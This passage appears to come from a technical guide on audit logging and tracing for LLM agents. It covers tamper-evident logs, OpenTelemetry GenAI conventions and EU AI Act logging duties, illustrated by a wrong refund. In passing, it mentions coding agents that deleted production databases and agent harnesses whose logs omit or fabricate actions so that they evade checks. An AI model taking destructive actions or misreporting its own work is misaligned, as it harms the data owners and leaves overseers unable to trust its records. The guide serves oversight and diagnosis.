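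Bindschaedler and colleagues tried edits and deletions at ten positions in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected nine of the ten and missed changes to the last entry. Adding a combined code for each batch of 100 entries detected all ten. The chain raised the median time to record an event from 6 to 48 microseconds, which is negligible beside a model call. To guard against a complete rewrite of the log, they also publish a code for each batch somewhere the operator does not control. Entries written since the last publication can still be rewritten, so publishing hourly leaves up to an hour of records unprotected.

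A hash chain cannot reveal that an event was left out of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a test from *Hearsay* with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because the harness had chained its false record correctly.

#### Synchronised clocks

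When several systems write to the record, the recorded order of events depends on their clocks. Zhao gives an invented example in which an authorisation server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent records sending it at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records delivery at 10:02:15. If the server's clock ran four seconds fast, it would record the approval at 10:02:15, and the agent would seem to have sent the email without permission.

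The machines can regularly synchronise their clocks with a common time source, but a small error always remains. If two clocks may differ by 50 milliseconds, their timestamps cannot reliably show the order of events 20 milliseconds apart. The record therefore needs identifiers that link a request to its answer. Within a single log, Bindschaedler and colleagues number the events with a counter and tag those that ran at the same time, so that an auditor does not assume that one event caused another just because it was logged first. Synchronisation also does not stop an administrator from entering a false time.

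#### Redaction

The recorder should remove passwords and access tokens before it writes an entry, because append-only storage would preserve them. AgentTrace's entries for web requests include the headers, which often carry access tokens. The recorder can replace a token with an identifier, so that the log still shows which credential the agent used. In the PocketOS deletion, such an identifier would have pointed investigators to the token for managing web domains.

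Personal data may have to stay in the record for a set period and then be erased. aiAuthZ encrypts the content of each entry and erases it when the retention period ends, but keeps the entry itself. The chain remains valid because its codes depend on fingerprints of the content. Bindschaedler and colleagues also encrypt each event under a separate key, so the operator can open three of 1,000 events for an auditor without revealing the rest.

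Redaction depends on recognising what to remove. A filter that looks for card numbers will miss a password that a customer types in the middle of a sentence. Redaction also cannot remove copies that other programs have already stored. A filter that removes too much can erase the sentence that misled the agent.

#### Gap detection

Gaps in sequence numbers reveal entries missing from the middle of a log. The program that captures an event should assign the number before sending the entry to storage, because otherwise an entry lost on the way leaves no gap. This matters most during busy periods, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) raises the question of whether an audit log stays complete under real load. Entries can also be incomplete. AgentLoupe captures at most about 128 kilobytes of a message at a time and flags any it cuts short.

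Missing entries at the end of a log leave no gap in the numbering. The recorder can send its latest entry number to another machine every minute, even when the agent is idle, so that a missed message or a log that ends before the last number sent is easy to notice.

Numbers cannot reveal an action that the recorder never captured. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails and one unapproved email, but logs only the approved ones. Its log is identical to that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. Zhao proves that no sound check can confirm from such a log that every email had approval. The cart with only a velocity sensor has the same problem, because its readings fit more than one position.

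The remedy is to compare the log with a record the agent does not write. The retailer can match every refund in the payment service's records with an entry in the agent's log, and every logged refund with a payment. In Zhao's example, the agent's signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. People may also have used that account, so the comparison cannot establish who sent the fourth email. The retailer should therefore give the agent its own account.

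### An acceptance test

Before the agent goes live, the retailer can test whether its records are good enough for diagnosis. One engineer plants a fault in a test copy of the system that is connected to a dummy payment service, for example by making the harness drop the instruction to refund only the damaged item. A colleague who does not know about the change receives only the record and has to say what happened, which step went wrong and what caused it. The retailer should mix in some runs without a fault, because someone who expects to find one may blame a harmless step.

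The engineer should plant at least one fault for each row of the table of what to record, and then damage the record. Zhao proposes deleting fields, whole entries or the independent log, and re-signing a shortened log so that it passes verification, but has not yet run this test. Sometimes the colleague should answer that the fault cannot be determined, and name the missing record. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest withholding one type of data at a time to see which types a diagnosis needs. If nobody can diagnose the double refund without timings, the retailer has to keep them.

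The test should also count the time spent searching. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for one safety check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only that entry. They wrote both the scenario and the searches, so the difference may be smaller in practice. But an engineer with a short undo window may not have time to read 79 entries.

If the colleague diagnoses all 20 planted faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, because someone who misses 14% of faults has about a 5% chance of diagnosing 20 in a row. That limit applies only to faults like the planted ones. The retailer should repeat the test after each update to the framework, since an update can stop a wrapper from recording while the agent continues to work normally.

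## Writing traces in a common format

The retailer's wrappers and payment gateway now write separate records, and the order database may write a third set. To follow one refund through all of them, an engineer needs the programs to use matching identifiers, and fields with the same names and meanings. Engineers who run websites made up of many services solved the identifier problem years ago with distributed tracing. Agreement on the fields for LLM agents is newer and still incomplete.

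### How separate programs build one trace

When a run begins, the harness generates a trace identifier, usually a random number of 32 hexadecimal characters. Every span in the run includes it, much as every AgentTrace entry includes the identifier of its run. Each span also has its own 16-character identifier. Every span except the first has a parent pointer, which is the identifier of the span that started it. The programs send their finished spans to a common store, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent pointers to arrange each group as a tree.

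For this to work, the gateway has to learn the identifiers that the harness chose. W3C Trace Context, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines a request header called "traceparent" that carries them. When the harness asks the gateway for a refund, the header might be:

`00-5e1f09c2a7b84d36913fc0de82a46b17-06d41c9b7ae25f38-01`

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the caller's current span identifier, and a set of flags. The gateway creates its own span, copies the trace identifier and stores the caller's span identifier as the new span's parent. If it then calls the payment service, it sends the same trace identifier but puts its own span identifier in the third part. An optional second header, "tracestate", carries data for particular tracing products.

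The 01 at the end means that the caller may be keeping this trace, so head sampling can apply one decision to the whole run. Level 2 of the standard also reserves 56 bits of the trace identifier for a random number, which services can use to agree on a sample. A service that wants 1% of traces can keep those whose number falls in the top 1% of the range, and every service that applies this rule keeps the same traces. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes telemetry formats and recording software, defined requirements for this random number in its tracing specification with *Release 1.42.0* (2025).

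If a proxy between the harness and the gateway drops the header, the gateway starts a new trace. The trace of the refund run then ends at the harness, and the payment appears as a separate run. The store can report a missing span in the middle of a tree because the span's children still point to it, but it can't detect a missing span at the end of a branch this way, because that span has no children.

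The header also does not prove where a request came from, because any program can send any identifiers. The retailer still needs the payment reference to match a logged refund to the money transferred.

Some work continues after the run that started it has ended. If the retailer holds refunds in a queue for an hour, the program that pays them can start a new trace and attach a span link, which points to a span in another trace.

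### The wrong refund as a tree

The trace of the $400 refund could have eight spans. The figures below are invented, and single digits replace the span identifiers.

| Span | Parent | Operation | Start (ms) | Duration (ms) | Tokens in / out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Invoke the refund agent | 0 | 5,440 | 8,310 / 180 |
| 2 | 1 | Model call | 10 | 1,190 | 1,900 / 60 |
| 3 | 1 | Tool: get orders | 1,210 | 140 | |
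| 4 | 1 | Tool: get policy | 1,210 | 90 | |
| 5 | 1 | Model call | 1,360 | 2,300 | 3,160 / 50 |
| 6 | 1 | Tool: refund payment | 3,670 | 640 | |
| 7 | 6 | Gateway: send refund | 3,690 | 600 | |
| 8 | 1 | Model call | 4,320 | 1,100 | 3,250 / 70 |

An engineer can start from the payment and work backwards. The trace has only one gateway span, which shows a single payment and no retry. The gateway recorded the amount as $400, which matches the arguments of the refund tool in span 6. The result of span 3 lists both orders with the right names and prices, so the database was correct. The mistake therefore occurred in span 5, where the model generated a refund call for the coffee machine.

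The token counts help explain what went wrong there. The model call in span 2 read 1,900 tokens, of which 400 were the customer's email about the kettle, and wrote 60. The order records added 700 tokens and the policy 900. If the harness had passed everything on, span 5 would have started with about 3,560 tokens, but it started with 3,160. The missing 400 match the length of the email, and the stored input of span 5 confirms that the harness removed the email to save space. The remaining input still included the fact that something had arrived damaged, but not which item it was.

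This sum is only approximate in a real trace, because formatting adds tokens and a harness may omit earlier reasoning from the next request. The sum also doesn't show that the model would have chosen the kettle if it had seen the email.

The tree doesn't link a tool call to the model call that requested it. Spans 5 and 6 are both children of span 1, so their parent pointers don't show that the model call in span 5 requested the refund in span 6. In this run, the order of events makes the connection obvious. If an agent issues several refunds at once, the engineer has to match each refund to its request using the tool call's identifier, which appears in both the model's reply and the tool span.

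### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

A trace store can arrange these spans without any special handling for model calls. But it needs standard names for operations and fields to search for every refund by a given model or add up tokens across agents. OpenTelemetry calls a set of such names "semantic conventions" and a field on a span an "attribute". The attributes for generative AI begin with "gen_ai".

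OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent`, mainly for agents that a remote service hosts, `invoke_agent` for running an agent, and `invoke_workflow` for a coordinated process that groups several agents. The `execute_tool` operation covers a tool call. A contributor with the username wrisa (2026) submitted `invoke_workflow` in January 2026, after a discussion of how to represent workflows. In the refund trace, span 1 would be an `invoke_agent` span and spans 3, 4 and 6 would be `execute_tool` spans. The model calls would be `chat` spans, which OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines.

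Each attribute has a requirement level:

| Level | When the recording code fills it in | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | Operation; provider of the model |
| Conditionally required | When a stated condition holds | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error |
| Recommended | By default, if the value is readily available | Token counts; temperature (a setting for randomness); reason the model stopped; model that answered |
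| Opt-in | Only if the operator switches it on | System instructions; input and output messages; definitions of the available tools |

The levels vary slightly between operations. For example, a workflow span requires only the operation, perhaps because its agents may use models from several providers.

OpenTelemetry has separate attributes for the requested model and the model that answered because a provider may serve a particular dated version under a general name. In its example, "gpt-4-0613" answers a request for "gpt-4". If refunds start going wrong on a day when the retailer changed nothing, the second attribute can show whether the provider switched versions.

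Tools that an agent reaches through MCP need further conventions because they run in a separate program. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) lists spans for the client and the server, measurements of how long each takes, and the use of W3C Trace Context to connect them. If the order lookup runs on an MCP server, the harness records a client span and the server records its own span as a child, so an engineer can see whether a slow lookup was delayed in the server or in transit. If the MCP server runs as a local process that exchanges messages without web headers, the harness can put the traceparent value in a metadata field of the message.

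These spans appear only if both programs emit them, and Boyu Wang cautions that not every MCP implementation does. If the server records nothing, the operator sees how long the lookup took, as measured from outside the server.

### What the defaults leave out

With the default settings, the refund trace would contain the names of the agent, its model and its tools, along with durations and token counts. It would show that the agent looked up the orders and the policy, called the refund tool and finished without an error. The customer's email, the order records, the policy text and the model's reply would be missing, because they are part of the messages, which are opt-in. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in, so the $400 would be missing unless the gateway recorded it.

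In the default trace, the engineer would still see that the input grew from 1,900 to 3,160 tokens, but without the lookup results they could not tell that it should have grown by 400 more. The trace also loses the link between spans 5 and 6, because it omits the model's reply, which contains one of the two copies of the tool call's identifier.

OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain personal data and that system instructions may contain sensitive information. Traces often go to an outside monitoring company, and engineers without access to the customer database may be able to read them. A developer who installs a recording library to measure response times may not expect it to export customers' emails.

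Traces can also take up a lot of space. OpenTelemetry recommends against recording tool definitions by default because they can be large. Messages can grow faster, because an agent usually sends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step conversation contains 20,000 tokens, but the inputs of its 20 model calls total 210,000. At four bytes a token, recording every input takes 840 KB, while recording the conversation once takes 80 KB. The retailer could store 840 KB cheaply, but a monitoring service that charges by volume may cost far more per gigabyte than plain storage.

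The monitoring vendor OpenObserve warns that leaving messages out makes bad replies harder to diagnose. An engineer can usually fix a slow database query without reading the rows, but usually needs the prompt and the reply to work out why a model answered badly. OpenObserve sells storage for such data, so it benefits when operators record more, but the case of the wrong refund supports its claim.

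Leaving message capture off by default is reasonable for a library that thousands of companies install without reading the manual, but not for an agent that can move money. The retailer should switch it on for runs that contain a payment. It could keep the text in a restricted store and put only a reference on the span. The conventions also include an event that records a model call's inputs and outputs independently of the trace, but Boyu Wang reports that OpenTelemetry's software does not yet support events in every programming language.

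When the retailer cannot keep a run's messages, it can record the order number, refund amount and policy version as custom attributes. It should also record the permissions in force, for which the agent conventions list no attribute.

### Version history and current status

Makers of recording tools began inventing their own field names in 2023, before any standard existed. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), OpenTelemetry formed a working group in April 2024, which at first covered only calls to models. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, describes versions 1.27 and 1.28 of the conventions, from mid-2024, as sparse, with nothing for tools or agents. He says the conventions became usable in mid-2025 with version 1.37, which introduced a structured message format, and that versions 1.38 to 1.41 filled in many of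 the gaps.

Version 1.37 also replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. To avoid breaking existing dashboards, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that older recording libraries should keep emitting their old version unless the operator sets an environment variable to select the new one. Groves found that even OpenTelemetry's own Python library emitted a format derived from version 1.28 by default. Two libraries installed on the same day in 2026 may therefore use field names from different years.

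In mid-2026 the project moved the generative AI conventions from its main collection to a new repository. A software catalogue already listed the new repository on 22 May, with 123 open issues. Boyu Wang reports that the move took place in June, with version 1.42.0 of the main conventions, so that the generative AI conventions could develop at their own pace. (OpenTelemetry numbers its tracing specification separately, and that specification reached 1.42.0 in February 2025.) The old address now has only a notice of the move and a link to the new address.

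OpenTelemetry's own documents suggest that the conventions are unfinished. In the last version before the move, the project marked every attribute beginning with "gen_ai" as "Development", the lowest level of maturity. Only general attributes, such as the error type and the server address, were stable. The front page of the new repository listed no releases and had "TODO" in place of the schema's address. Web reports conflict, with Business Tech Navigator calling the conventions a release and OpenObserve writing that their stability varies by area.

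Boyu Wang, writing on 6 October, found the conventions still marked as Development, with no official release as of 21 August, so they had not become stable in June. The old definitions are marked as deprecated only because they moved, but some readers may have taken the deprecation notices or the new version number as a sign of stability.

An operator can still use the conventions. *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* (Anhaia, 2026) counts eleven attributes that had not changed in twelve months and seven that had. The retailer should store the version of the conventions with every trace, because attribute names may change while it still keeps the trace. A search for all refunds that used one provider, across traces from before and after an upgrade, has to look for both the old attribute and the new one.

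### OpenInference, PROV and the IETF

OpenTelemetry's conventions are one of several formats that an operator could choose. (ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging for AI systems, belongs with the legal requirements in the next section.)

OpenInference is a set of conventions from Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems. It uses the same trace and span identifiers as OpenTelemetry but names its attributes differently, for example `llm.model_name` for the model. Every span has a declared kind, such as model call, agent, tool, retrieval or guardrail. A guardrail is a check on what goes into or comes out of the model, and OpenTelemetry's list of operations has no separate entry for it. OpenInference records inputs and outputs unless the operator hides them, so a retailer using the default settings would have had the customer's email in the trace.

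Groves nevertheless puts OpenInference in his lowest tier, because its adapter removes the "gen_ai" attributes and rewrites them under its own names. A monitoring service that doesn't recognise those names can't use the attributes. His personal ranking measures how closely a tool follows OpenTelemetry, so it doesn't show how well an engineer could diagnose a fault from the resulting traces.

PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, describes where data came from. It has entities (such as a document or a record), activities that use and generate entities, and agents that bear responsibility for them. An agent in PROV can be a person, an organisation or a program. The wrong refund could be written as follows:

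- The model call used the order records and version 7 of the policy.
- The model call generated the refund instruction.
- The payment used the refund instruction.
- The refund program acted on behalf of the retailer.

This form suits questions that span several runs. If version 7 of the policy contains a mistake, the retailer can follow the "used" relations to every refund that depended on it. With ordinary traces, an engineer would have to search the messages of each run, if anyone had kept them. PROV has start and end times for activities but no standard fields for tokens or model settings, although users can add them. *PROV-AGENT*, one of the systems that Wang, Sun and colleagues survey, builds this lineage while an agent runs. They point out that these relations depend on how complete the underlying record is.

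The SCITT working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, has a design that deals with trust in records. The issuer of a statement signs it and submits it to a service that keeps an append-only log, and the service returns a receipt. The retailer could use such a service to publish the codes for its batches of log entries. Like a hash chain, a receipt does not establish that the entries were true or define their fields.

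Anyone can propose an audit format designed for agents by submitting an Internet-Draft to the IETF. The draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. An operator should check a draft's date and treat it as a proposal, even if a product claims to comply with it.

| Format | Basic unit | What it expresses best | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Timed span | Order, duration, errors and token use across services | Message text by default; permissions |
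| OpenInference | Timed span with a declared kind | The same, with message text by default | Names that every monitoring service recognises |
| PROV | Entity, activity, agent | Which data went into which result, and on whose behalf | Standard fields for tokens and model settings |
| SCITT | Signed statement with a receipt | Who registered a record | The meaning of the record |

The retailer could use OpenTelemetry for its traces because the payment gateway and other ordinary services can emit the same format. It could add the policy version as an attribute. PROV is worth the extra work when many runs reuse the same documents or one agent's output becomes another's input.

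### Same field, different meaning

A common format is supposed to let an operator compare agents built with different software. Groves examined 13 recording tools and agent frameworks that emit OpenTelemetry data. He put five in his top tier and two just below it. Of the other six, three followed the conventions only partly, one used the right names but the wrong value types, and two converted the standard attributes into their own.

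The resulting errors can be hard to notice. Groves warns that a mismatched attribute name puts a zero on a dashboard without raising an error. Anhaia describes a search by model name that misses 40% of the spans because one library uses `llm.model_name`. A wrapper can also create duplicate spans by recording a call that the framework already records. An engineer could mistake the duplicates for a double refund and would need the payment reference to rule that out.

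An operator can find many of these errors automatically. OpenTelemetry's Weaver program checks attributes against the official list, and a short conversion program can rename old attributes. But two records that pass every check can still mean different things.

For example, libraries can record different input token counts for the same prompt. Providers can cache the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and OpenTelemetry specifies that the input count should include these cached tokens. OpenAI's API includes them in the count it returns, while Anthropic's reports them separately. If 10,000 of a prompt's 10,500 tokens come from the cache, a library that adds up Anthropic's figures records the correct count of 10,500, while one that copies only the basic input count records 500. Both are valid whole numbers in the right field, but an engineer who applied the arithmetic from the refund trace to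 the 500 would wrongly conclude that the harness had dropped almost the whole conversation.

Token totals cause a similar problem. Span 1 of the refund trace shows 8,310 input tokens, the sum of the three model calls beneath it. A dashboard that adds up every span would count those tokens twice and report 16,620. If another framework left the count off its agent spans, its agent would seem to use half as many tokens for the same work.

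The OpenTelemetry conventions allow frameworks to represent coordination differently. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) uses special agents to direct other agents, and the conventions allow it to record them as `invoke_agent`. CrewAI, another framework, treats a group of agents as a separate entity called a crew, so it should record the group as `invoke_workflow`. For one coordinator and three workers, ADK would record four agent invocations and CrewAI would record three. A comparison of failures per agent invocation would therefore use different denominators, even though both frameworks follow the conventions.

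The provider attribute is uncertain too. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format, and the recording code may not be able to identify which company runs the service. OpenTelemetry therefore defines the attribute as the best identification the code can make, which may differ from the actual provider. A retailer comparing error rates between providers could assign one company's failures to another.

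Wang, Sun and colleagues also conclude that, in research systems that convert traces from several sources into one format, someone has to write conversion rules for each source, and two records given the same type may still describe different kinds of event. They base this on how the conversions work and do not count how often a field changes meaning. One system they review, *FOAP*, uses a language model to convert unfamiliar records as they arrive. It tolerates format changes better than fixed rules do, but its success rate fell as the records became more varied.

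Before comparing agents built on two frameworks, the retailer can run the same scripted refund through both, using a dummy model that returns fixed replies and token counts so that the correct value of every field is known in advance. The script should include a cached prompt, a failed tool call and a handover between agents, because the frameworks are most likely to differ there. If a field differs, the retailer needs to write a conversion rule for it or leave it out of the comparison. The retailer should also keep the original records alongside the converted ones, as FOAP does, so that it can convert them again if a rule turns out to be wrong.

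## Meeting the standards and laws that require logs

The retailer has so far chosen what to record based on its own needs. A law can require it to record more events, set how long it must keep the records and let an authority inspect them. The main law for AI systems is the European Union's AI Act, which also applies to companies outside the EU if someone uses their system's output in the EU. Its logging duties cover only systems it classes as high-risk, and many agents are not in that class.

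### Who has to record and keep what

The Act divides most duties between a provider and a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The company that runs an agent is therefore its deployer, and also its provider if it built the agent for its own use. The Act's term "operator" also covers importers, distributors and product manufacturers in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

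The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring once the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation.

The article lists minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems have to decide for themselves which events to log. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each output with information about how the system produced it, so that an engineer can find inputs that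 cause unwanted behaviour and notice when performance drifts.

Article 12 does not mention prompts, stated reasoning or permissions. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. Suppose a recruiter approves 300 of an agent's rejections in ten minutes. If the log contains only the approvals, she appears to have reviewed every case, but timestamps would show that she spent an average of two seconds on each. This is a good reason to record the timing of approvals, though it is less certain that the law requires it. The article requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, and no court has yet decided how much that includes.

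*Article 19* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires.

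The words "under their control" determine which logs each party must keep. If a recruitment company hosts a screening agent for an employer, the recruitment company probably controls the detailed traces, and the employer controls only the results it has downloaded. If the employer runs the agent on its own servers, the employer probably controls the traces instead. Neither article requires one party to send its logs to the other, so an employer that wants the traces needs a contract that gives it access. A company that only supplies the language model is not the agent's provider, and these articles do not require it to keep its records of calls to the model.

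Six months may be too short a time to keep logs. Suppose the agent rejects a job applicant in January, the employer deletes the logs in July, and the applicant complains of discrimination in September. The employer can no longer show how the agent ranked her. The retention period also has to suit the system's purpose, so an auditor could reasonably ask why the employer chose the minimum for a decision that people may dispute much later.

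Breaching these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### When the duties begin

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

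Legislators said they delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, so the duties will begin even if the standards are unfinished. A provider would then have to show directly that its logs satisfy Article 12.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An LLM agent is unlikely to keep this exemption for long, because its operator will want to replace the model or add tools. The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a substantial modification, which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Replacing the model may or may not count as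 one, so an operator that relies on the exemption should record every change and why it considers the change minor.

The Omnibus removed industrial machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act and gave the European Commission until 2 August 2028 to add matching requirements to the machinery rules. The articles that those requirements must reflect include 12 and 19, but not 26. The manufacturer of an AI safety controller for a factory press will therefore have logging duties, but the factory that runs it may have no equivalent duty to keep the logs.

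### Are these three agents covered?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out the two ways a system can be high-risk. Either it is, or is a safety component of, an Annex I product that needs a third-party assessment, or its intended use appears in Annex III. Acting without approval does not make an agent high-risk. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" in a new annex, but only as a category of technology that certification bodies can apply to assess. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

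An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk under Annex III, which includes systems intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that the agent remains in this class even when a recruiter makes the final decision, if it materially influences that decision. Article 6(3) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow preparatory task. But it does not exempt systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. An agent that only schedules interviews would probably not be high-risk.

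An agent that writes code is normally not covered, because Annex III does not list programming. The agents that deleted the databases of SaaStr's founder, PocketOS and Grigorev were all coding agents, so Article 12 would not have required a log of those deletions. Coverage depends on the intended use, so the same agent would fall under the employment heading if a company sold it to assess customers' programmers. If a team uses the agent to write a screening program, that program can be high-risk even though the agent is not.

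The agent that controls part of a power grid is the hardest of the three to classify. Annex III covers AI systems that serve as safety components in the supply of electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this a narrow gateway because a system must meet several conditions at once. Under recital 7 of the Omnibus, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A system intended solely for efficiency, automation or better performance does not have a safety function.

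An agent that disconnects some customers to stop an overloaded line from catching fire performs a safety function, so it is very likely high-risk and must log from December 2027. An agent that only chooses when to charge batteries, so as to buy cheap power, is probably not high-risk. The European Commission reasons similarly in a draft on critical infrastructure, where it concludes that a system that can detect a danger but cannot intervene lacks a safety function. An agent that both disconnects customers for safety and schedules charging is not "solely" an optimiser, so its provider should assume that it is covered.

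The provider decides the intended purpose, which gives it a reason to describe a borderline agent as an efficiency tool. If a provider claims the Article 6(3) exemption, an authority can ask to see its assessment. A utility that buys the agent would benefit from comparing the stated purpose with the switches the agent can operate.

The retailer's refund agent appears in neither annex. Since 2 August 2026, the retailer has had to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but that duty does not require a log. The retailer's reasons for keeping one are practical, including disputes like the one Air Canada lost.

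### ISO/IEC 24970 and the European draft

A provider of a high-risk system still has to turn Article 12 into a list of events and fields. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, is meant to help. It covers common capabilities and requirements for recording events in AI systems of any kind. The preview of the 2025 draft in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* groups the triggers for a log entry under three headings:

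- Operation, including software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, and users' requests and their outcomes.
- Automated monitoring, including bias, changes in the model's performance and inputs outside the system's intended domain.
- Human oversight, such as a person's intervention.

Other clauses cover the information in each entry, log storage, and access for users, providers and third parties. *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German engineering association VDE, lists information to log, including error codes, severity, retries, recovery steps, timestamps and component identifiers.

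Annex A contains the information model and gives an example of how to structure the data. The annex is "informative", so a company can conform to the standard without using it. VDE confirms that the draft imposes no fixed schema. Two conforming logs can therefore have different fields, and an operator comparing them still needs a shared format such as OpenTelemetry's.

The standard is designed for use with a risk management system. In practice, a company first identifies what could go wrong, then decides which events would reveal it, and sets triggers to log those events. According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, and what is important may change later. The risk assessment therefore needs updating after deployment.

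In the wrong-refund case, the log's contents would depend heavily on that assessment. The customer's request and its outcome are both triggers, so a conforming log would probably contain an entry for each. But the payment service reported no error, and $400 is not an unusual amount. If the retailer had not anticipated that the agent might choose the wrong order, the entries might omit the order number. VDE's list also leaves out the agent's permissions and stated reasoning, though a company can add both.

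#### Publication and harmonisation

The draft was open for voting from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had reached the final-draft stage. Later records conflict on whether it has been published. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" without calling it a draft, which suggests that the international text is out. But the page gives no publication date, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still lists the final draft. The European version is unfinished. DIN labels it "FprEN", the code for a final draft, and iTeh Standards gives its publication date as 14 June 2027.

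The European draft prEN 18229-1 deals more directly with the AI Act. According to VDE, it covers how to implement logging, how to use risk management to identify events, and what providers and deployers need for monitoring. It refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for design guidance. Smith describes this as a deliberate division of labour, in which the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the law. Annex Z of the European standard matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

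That match matters because of a legal benefit called the presumption of conformity. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, the standard is called "harmonised", and authorities presume that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. In June 2026, prEN 18229-1 had only reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment and vote on a draft. The Official Journal does not appear to have cited either text. A supplier that advertises "24970 compliance" may have good logs, but that claim does not yet give it a presumption of conformity with the Act.

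### Grading transparency by audience

The AI Act distinguishes companies by their role. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, instead has separate scales for users, the general public, certification bodies, incident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes, because these groups need to know different things. Each scale runs from 0, which means no transparency, to 5. At level 3 for users, for example, a person can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 they can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

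A designer can use the levels to set a target for a new system or to assess an existing one. The separate grades are useful because a single score could hide a serious gap. For example, the retailer's agent might score well for investigators, who can read its full traces, but 0 for customers, who learn only that their money is on its way. An LLM agent can seem to reach level 3 simply because it answers any "why" question fluently. Those answers may be false, so an assessor should test them before awarding the grade.

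Alan Winfield, who led the work on IEEE 7001, had earlier argued with Marina Jirotka in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder for investigators to use. The recorder would continuously store timestamped sensor data, decisions and motor commands. They call the box "ethical" because they think nobody can hold a robot's makers and operators responsible for an accident without such a record.

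For an LLM agent, the text the model receives takes the place of the sensor readings, and its tool calls take the place of the motor commands. But a robot that chooses among a few programmed options can also record the score of each option and which one it selected. A language model has no comparable list of options, so an ethical black box for the refund agent would not show why it made its choice.

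### A fixed list or a risk assessment

Flight recorders are useful partly because investigators know in advance what they will contain. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach to cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway without the driver steering, and it requires each car to have a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. The regulation lists about a dozen occurrences, among them:

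- the system being switched on or off, or overridden by the driver;
- a demand that the driver take over;
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre;
- a detected collision;
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each entry contains little more than the type of occurrence, its reason where relevant, the date and time, and the software version. The time must be accurate to within a second. The data must survive a crash of specified severity, and the manufacturer must protect it from tampering.

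The main question after a crash is whether the driver or the system was in control, and investigators can answer it for any make of car from this list of events. Police and insurers don't have to learn each manufacturer's event format, and a test laboratory can trigger every event on the list and check that it was recorded. The manufacturer, which may be liable for the crash, doesn't choose which events are recorded. The recorder also stores very little about the driver, so it raises fewer privacy problems than a full trace.

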